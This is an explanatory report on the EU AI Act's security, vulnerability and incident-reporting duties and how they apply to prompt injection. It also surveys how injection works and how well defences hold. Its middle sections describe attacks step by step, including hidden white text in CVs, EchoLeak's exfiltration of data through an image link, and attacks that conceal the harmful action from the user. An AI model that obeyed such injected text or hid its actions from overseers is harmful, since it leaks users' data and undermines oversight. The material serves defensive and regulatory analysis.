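# The EU AI Act's duties on security, vulnerabilities and incident reporting, and how they apply to prompt injection

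## Who the Act binds, to what, and since when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main rules start to apply in stages up to August 2028. Like the EU's older product safety laws, it requires companies to meet certain requirements before they offer a product in the EU and to monitor the product afterwards. The requirements grow with the harm the product could do. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but most AI products face no requirements. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts their share at 85%, an estimate from when the Commission was preparing the proposal for the Act.

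The heavier requirements include security. Companies subject to them must test their AI, reduce the risks they find, protect the AI against attack and tell the authorities when it leads to serious harm. Which of these duties a company has depends on whether it makes a model or a system, how capable the model is and what the system is for.

### Models and systems

A model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is something people or other software can use, and it often contains a model. According to Recital 97 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), models are components that become systems only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system because it combines a language model with a chat window, user accounts and filters.

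The Act's rules for models cover only general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. The Commission expects that an agent will usually contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, so the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can both apply.

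Most of the duties fall on providers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Companies based elsewhere count too if they offer their products in the EU. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. For example, a bank that buys a chatbot for its staff is a deployer.

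### What each provider owes

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties, none of which is to secure the model. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model, but those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these two duties unless the model is among the most advanced.

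Article 55 adds security duties, but only for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the models and the infrastructure they run on.

A model usually falls into this class because of the size of its training run. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission has estimated that such a run costs tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies develop these models.

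Training compute is a rough measure of capability, and the Act allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which draws on the July 2025 guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive, so models that run agents could realistically be designated. The Commission can also change the threshold.

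An AI system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or if it is a safety component of such a product. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and Article 15 requires their systems to be accurate, robust and secure.

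An assistant that summarises a user's private email is listed in neither annex. It may be very vulnerable to attack, but apart from some transparency rules, the Act regulates it only through the duties that apply to its underlying model.

One product can trigger all of these duties. Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells an assistant, built on that model, that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. As the provider of a general-purpose model, the company owes the Article 53 duties, and because its training run is over the threshold, it also owes the Article 55 duties. These duties apply even if it doesn't sell the model separately. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system. The company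 is also the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III covers recruitment. An employer who uses the assistant to fill vacancies is a deployer.

Now suppose a small software firm licenses the model and builds the assistant. The model's developer keeps the duties under Articles 53 and 55, and the software firm takes on the duties for high-risk systems. The firm can hardly make the assistant secure without knowing how the model behaves under attack. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will therefore require the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will give.

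The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. If the software firm builds the assistant on another group's model, a national market surveillance authority normally supervises it.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and prompt injection

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a product do something its owner does not want. A security incident is an event in which the product's security fails, for instance because someone uses a vulnerability to read private data. Vulnerability management is the continuing work of finding vulnerabilities, ranking them by urgency, fixing them and disclosing them.

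The Act's list of definitions contains none of these terms. It does define a "serious incident" by the harm that results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Security incidents and serious incidents therefore overlap only in part. If a thief copies harmless files, that is a security incident but not a serious one. A malfunction in a medical system that injures a patient is a serious incident even though no attacker was involved.

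Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

In the recruitment example, an applicant could add white text on a white background to a CV, telling the model to rank this candidate first. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow such instructions. If this works, the employer has had a security incident and may well not have noticed. Whether it is also a serious incident depends on the harm that follows.

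### How codes, guidelines and standards fill in the wording

The Act's articles do not mention prompt injection and state their security requirements in general terms. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and Article 55 an "adequate" one. Three kinds of document partly define these terms, and they differ considerably in legal force.

For general-purpose AI models, the main guide to compliance is the Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories listed there include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral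 AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them.

A signatory that keeps to the code is in a good position with the AI Office, but the Commission could still find that it has broken the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law officially named the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states in recital 41 that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act.

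The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act and so how it is likely to enforce it. They do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. Some of the most relevant guidelines have been late. The Act required guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance on which systems are high-risk was also still a draft in mid-August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

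Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry the most weight. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, a provider who meets it is presumed to conform with the duties it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use one has to make the whole case for compliance itself. The standards for high-risk systems are late, and lawmakers gave that as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

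### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Many guides still give the old dates. The European Commission updated the timeline in its FAQ, but the answer there about high-risk systems already on the market still gives 2 August 2026. The dates below follow the amended Articles 111 and 113. The full text of the amended Article 113 is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

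| Date | What starts to apply | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | Providers of models new to the market from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those duties; most other parts of the Act | Providers of general-purpose models, among others |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for older general-purpose models | Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
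| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III | Providers and deployers in areas such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I | Providers and deployers of AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Their providers and deployers |

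For their first year, the model duties were legally binding but could not be enforced. During that time, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and impose fines when these talks are not enough.

If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few weeks. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment tool looks like a significant change, and a small security patch probably isn't one, but the Omnibus contains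 no test for cases in between.

### Whether Article 73 binds anyone yet

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Its starting date is less clear than the others. On its face, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date.

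Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* goes further and reads the Omnibus as bringing the reporting duty forward for some Annex I products. The wording of Article 113 gives this reading some support. The original version delayed the classification rule for those products, and all corresponding obligations, until August 2027. Those obligations would naturally include the reporting duty in Article 73. The new version delays only parts of Chapter III.

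But even when Article 73 is in application, it binds nobody before 2 December 2027, because no system is high-risk in the legal sense until then. In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 73*, the duty falls on "providers of high-risk AI systems". Article 6 creates that class, which the Act's list of definitions does not define. The Omnibus postponed all of Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains Article 6, except a paragraph about guidelines.

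Article 111 supports the same reading. For high-risk systems on the market before the Chapter III date, the whole Regulation, not just that chapter, applies only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. This includes any high-risk system on sale today. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is also consistent with this reading. Its list of rules that authorities can enforce from 2 August 2026 covers general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy, but not high-risk systems.

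The better reading is that Article 73 binds nobody before 2 December 2027, and nobody whose system is high-risk only under Annex I before 2 August 2028. On that reading, the only duty to report serious incidents that applies under the Act before December 2027 is in Article 55, and it covers only providers of models with systemic risk. However, lawmakers could have settled the question by adding Article 73 to the list of postponed provisions, and a court might give weight to the fact that they did not.

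## How prompt injection works and how well defences hold

A job applicant who hides a line of white text in a CV relies entirely on how a language model processes its input, and needs no access to the employer's computers.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

An application built on a language model combines text from several sources into the model's input. The developer writes standing instructions, such as "score each CV against the job description". The user adds a request. The software then fetches whatever the task needs, perhaps a CV, an email or a web page, and adds it to the same text. It splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats.

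This procedure does not distinguish tokens that are instructions from tokens that are data. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers label the different parts of the input, and training teaches models to give the developer's part more weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the right wording can overcome what the model learned about weighting them.

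Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work, because users often want it to follow such instructions. For example, someone who tells an assistant to "send Anna what she asks for in her email" needs it to act on Anna's request. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on what the user wanted, and the model has to guess that from the same text that may contain the attack.

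### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override higher-priority system or developer instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to exceed its discount limit. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in someone else's content, and the user is usually the victim. Indirect attacks have been harder to stop. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from the company's automated attacker but on 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

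*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get harmful content such as weapons instructions, while in prompt injection a third party works against the user, usually to steal data or trigger an action. Direct injection doesn't fit neatly into either category, and one message can be both a jailbreak and an injection.

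Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, when an attacker plants material in a model's training data. The effect stays in the trained model. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while the injected text is in the model's input.

Developers can patch an ordinary software flaw once they find the mistake in the code. Prompt injection is not caused by a faulty line of code, although ordinary flaws in the surrounding software often make its consequences worse.

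### What makes an injection dangerous

An injected instruction can do only what the system around the model allows. If a chatbot can only summarise a web page, the worst result is a bad summary. An attacker can use an injection to steal data only if the system can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send something out. Other harms don't need all three conditions. For example, an injection can make the recruitment tool rank the wrong candidate first even if the tool can't send anything out.

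Many popular products have the full combination, because an email assistant must read messages from outsiders, look things up and reply. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and waits for an agent to summarise them.

### EchoLeak

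Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a user's email and the files the user could open. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make Copilot pass some of that material to an attacker. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An employee receives an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, its search for relevant material retrieves the email. Copilot follows the instructions and copies sensitive details from the material it is using to answer into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee clicks nothing and sees, at most, what looks like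 a broken image.

Microsoft had three safeguards in place, and all three failed. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) looked for injected instructions but missed the email because it read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside content on request. Only the first failure is specific to AI, and web developers have been closing gaps like the other two for decades.

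Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft started repairs in the spring and finished in May 2025 by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June, under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). A company that ranks its repairs by score would have given the flaw a different priority depending on which rating it used. EchoLeak put emails and files at risk, but Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers.

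The repair closed one route, but similar attacks have used others. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. An injected email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, which the user still had to click. In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might not have shown anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

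### What each defence stops and what it costs

Most published defences looked strong until someone adapted attacks to them. Researchers usually test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, therefore tailored attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections. They used automated attackers that wrote a text, scored the result and revised the text repeatedly, using large amounts of computing power. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The tests differed between defences, so the figures below can't be used to rank them.

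**Training.** Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, which teaches it to resist similar ones. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, 2% of the attacks in a standard test succeeded, as did 96% of the tailored attacks. Nasr and colleagues draw on earlier work on image recognition, where training brought real robustness only if the attacks kept improving during the training.

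OpenAI has since tried something close to that. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded when an injection worked, and the defenders were rewarded when they resisted it and still finished their task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of direct attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability. The main drawback is the computing power required, because GPT-Red's training was on the scale of some of the company's largest runs of this type and each new model has to be trained against the attacks again.

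**Input filters.** A second, smaller model can screen incoming text and block whatever looks like an injection. Filters are easy to add and catch careless attackers, but they also block some innocent text, and stricter settings block more. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office policy, which no filter could flag without raising many false alarms.

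**Separating trusted from untrusted text.** The simplest method is to mark outside text as data and tell the model not to obey it, or to repeat the user's request after it. The marks are only more tokens in the input, so the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. In the same study, two such methods let through as little as 1% of standard attacks but more than 95% of tailored ones.

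The stricter version uses software to keep outside text away from the part of the system that decides what to do next, so a malicious email can corrupt a summary but can't start a new action. The assistant then can't do tasks whose steps are set out in an email. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options that exclude outside messages from the material Copilot uses in some settings. With those messages excluded, Copilot will sometimes miss information the user needs.

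**Limits on what the agent may do.** David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company wouldn't let a random correspondent open its files, so a model reading that correspondent's email shouldn't be able to open them either. If ordinary code enforces the limit, nothing written in the email can override it. But this defence also reduces usefulness the most, since people want an email assistant largely to read mail from strangers and then act on it.

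**Human approval.** The system can ask the user before it sends a message or spends money. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These tests were not specifically about injection, and the policy was an instruction to the model, so an attacker could try to override it. It would be safer for the software to block the action until the user approves it. Even then, the user has to understand the request, and people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

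### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes one large public test of indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it as a competition, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering coding, software tool use and control of a computer through its screen. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside content. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no trace of it in the final answer to the user.

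Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The requirement to hide the attack matters for human oversight because, although agents keep logs of their actions, Dziemian and colleagues consider the logs too long and complex for users to check in practice.

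Attackers in the competition had more help than usual, because they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for this type of one-shot attack. But human contestants may no longer be the strongest attackers. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in every scenario of a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported the reverse, with GPT-Red breaking GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of the competition's set and human attackers doing so in 13%.

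Gray Swan also turned the strongest attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which developers now cite in their system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, as reported in September 2026.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
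| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The comparison between companies is rough because the two sets of attacks differed slightly, and OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections against injection. The scores also go out of date quickly. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, its score was 4.8%. Anthropic had changed some of the test conditions, but much of the rise probably came from the 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios it had added.

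Anthropic's results are much worse against an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. The stronger of its two versions succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, the success rate per attempt fell to 13%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios. No real attacker gets to practise on the exact target, so Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast.

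Fable 5.1 has a separate filter against misuse for hacking, and when it triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to roughly 64% of the requests, and every attack that succeeded without detectors was on an answer from the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself, though the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, which would make Fable 5.1 look slightly more resistant than it is. The filter against hacking misuse seems to have left users more exposed to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

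### Why a low rate per attempt can be a high one overall

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5%, the best rate in the competition, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100), and about a 92% chance in 500.

The formula overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost everything, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same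 pattern in a test of screen control. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts near certainty. Safeguards lowered that still very high rate only to 57.1%.

An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts on one company may also be detected, since failed attempts can leave unusual tool calls in the logs. Sending one email to many people is easier. If an attack works on 0.1% of the agents that read it and 10,000 agents do, the expected number of victims is ten. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, although the actual number could then range from zero to far more than ten.

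### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The NCSC bases its argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, someone types database commands into, say, a search box, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the programmer's command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

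David C argues that language models can't be cured this way, because they have no separate channel for commands. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers can make attacks rarer and less damaging but should plan for some to succeed, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that. David C also warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when SQL was already at the core of many websites that had no protection against it.

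David C says this is very likely but doesn't claim to have proved it. OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

Those who are optimistic about defences point to recent results. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder reported that attackers had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with two extra layers of protection, and 3.7% without them. With those layers on, the rate was also zero for Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, but testers had first developed the attacks on an older model. In OpenAI's internal tests, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. But progress has not always been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting quietly, beneath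 a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 had become less effective at blocking injections.

These results don't refute the NCSC's argument, and wouldn't even if the rates fell a good deal further, because the argument is about guarantees. A parameterised query works against every possible input, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone tried. As Nasr and colleagues point out, the most a test can do is fail to show that a defence is broken.

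Even when developers can't guarantee what the model will do, they can sometimes reliably prevent some harms from injection by limiting what the rest of the system allows. For example, if ordinary code gives an assistant no way to send data out, an email containing injected instructions can't make it leak a file, however persuasive the wording.

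## What providers of general-purpose models must do about robustness and security

Many firms that build products on a language model depend on its provider to find out how the model behaves under attack, but the Act requires this testing only from providers of the most advanced models.

### What Article 53 requires of every provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires providers to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations" and to meet their own duties under the Act.

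A tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, and a firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model needs to know about it. A provider who knows that its model is vulnerable to prompt injection therefore probably has to tell such firms. But it can protect its trade secrets, and the article doesn't require it to look for the weakness. Providers of most open-source models don't have to provide this information.

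Article 53 does not expressly require providers to secure their models, attack them in tests or report incidents. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation under Article 53 must contain. Under Section 2 of the annex, only providers of models with systemic risk must describe adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Other providers describe such things as the model's architecture, training data, energy consumption and acceptable uses. Section 2 only requires a description of the testing, and the duty to carry it out comes from Article 55.

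### What Article 55 adds

Point (a) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. Recital 114, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, adds that evaluation is especially necessary before the model first goes on the market. Either the provider or an independent outsider can do the testing. The stated aim of the testing is to identify and reduce systemic risks, so a provider doesn't have to test for every possible misuse of the model.

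Point (b) requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and the people who use it. A flaw that exposes one company's files is unlikely to qualify, but one that lets an attacker reach millions of users might.

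Point (d) requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" probably means the same as "appropriate", the level that Article 15 requires of high-risk systems, but this is unclear. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) considers both this reading and the alternative, that "adequate" sets a lower standard. Recital 115 uses both words in a single sentence, and the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act have one word for both. All the official language versions have equal legal force. In everyday English, however, "adequate" suggests a minimum, and a lower standard would make some sense for a model with too many uses for its provider to foresee every threat.

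Nolte and colleagues also find that the Act has no robustness duty for general-purpose models. The Act uses "robustness" to mean resistance to accidental problems, such as errors or unusual data, and "cybersecurity" to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. A provider therefore doesn't breach Article 55 merely because its general-purpose model makes more mistakes when the input is noisy. If those mistakes could amount to a systemic risk, the provider would have to address them under point (b). Prompt injection is deliberate, so the lack of a robustness duty doesn't determine how the Act treats it.

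### How the Code of Practice turns this into steps

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into procedures. A provider who signs the chapter starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that explains how it will assess systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The provider must finish the Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for instance, its safeguards have become much less effective. A new kind of attack that defeats them could therefore require an early review.

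The provider then identifies the systemic risks of each model. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for others. The examples in the chapter include risks to critical infrastructure, privacy and economic security.

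For each risk, the provider works out scenarios, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also give the model tools and surrounding software like those it will have in use, so a test in a bare chat window wouldn't be enough for a model that will run email agents. The chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If the case for releasing the model relies on safeguards, testers have to attack those too.

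Recital 114 allows either internal or external testing, but signatories to the Code of Practice normally need both. The external evaluators must be financially independent of the provider and have expertise in the risk. A provider doesn't need them if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

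That decision depends on thresholds the provider has set in its Framework. For the four named risks, the thresholds must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. The provider must also leave a safety margin, partly because someone might get around its safeguards. If a risk is above the acceptable level, the provider must reduce it before proceeding, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

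CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomes the requirement that companies set thresholds in advance, because they then can't simply relax their standards when a release is near. But it notes that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. A company can also amend its Framework, though it has to record how and why.

### Safeguards that can withstand attack

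Commitment 5 of the Code requires safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its safeguards. Providers can choose their measures. Suggestions from Samwald and colleagues include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Filters and training are also common defences against prompt injection.

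The Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The provider decides what is sufficient, taking into account how it releases the model, and must explain its reasoning and the limitations of its safeguards to the AI Office. The quality of that judgement depends heavily on how the provider tests the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues showed that testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks can be very misleading. The Code requires these tests to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which in 2026 arguably include attacks that adapt to the defence.

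### Protection against theft and insiders

Commitment 6 covers protecting the model from theft and other unauthorised access. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the provider's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The provider must therefore set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should be able to stop.

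The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues define them as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have tools and servers for major attacks but no access to the company. The minimum does not expressly include attacks by states, but a provider must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models with access to sensitive resources.

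Appendix 4 lists measures for meeting the goal:

| Aim | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders off the company's network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Protect unreleased weights | A register of all devices that hold copies, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
| Limit access to weights in use | Approval for each person and program, with a check at least every six months; limits on the rate of output |
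| Stop insiders, including AI models | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes (isolated environments) around models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Check that the protection works | Simulated attacks, outside reviews where the company lacks expertise, intrusion detection |

A provider can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same aim if it justifies the change to the AI Office. It can also phase them in as a model becomes more capable. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends when the provider publishes the model's own weights.

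### The Model Report

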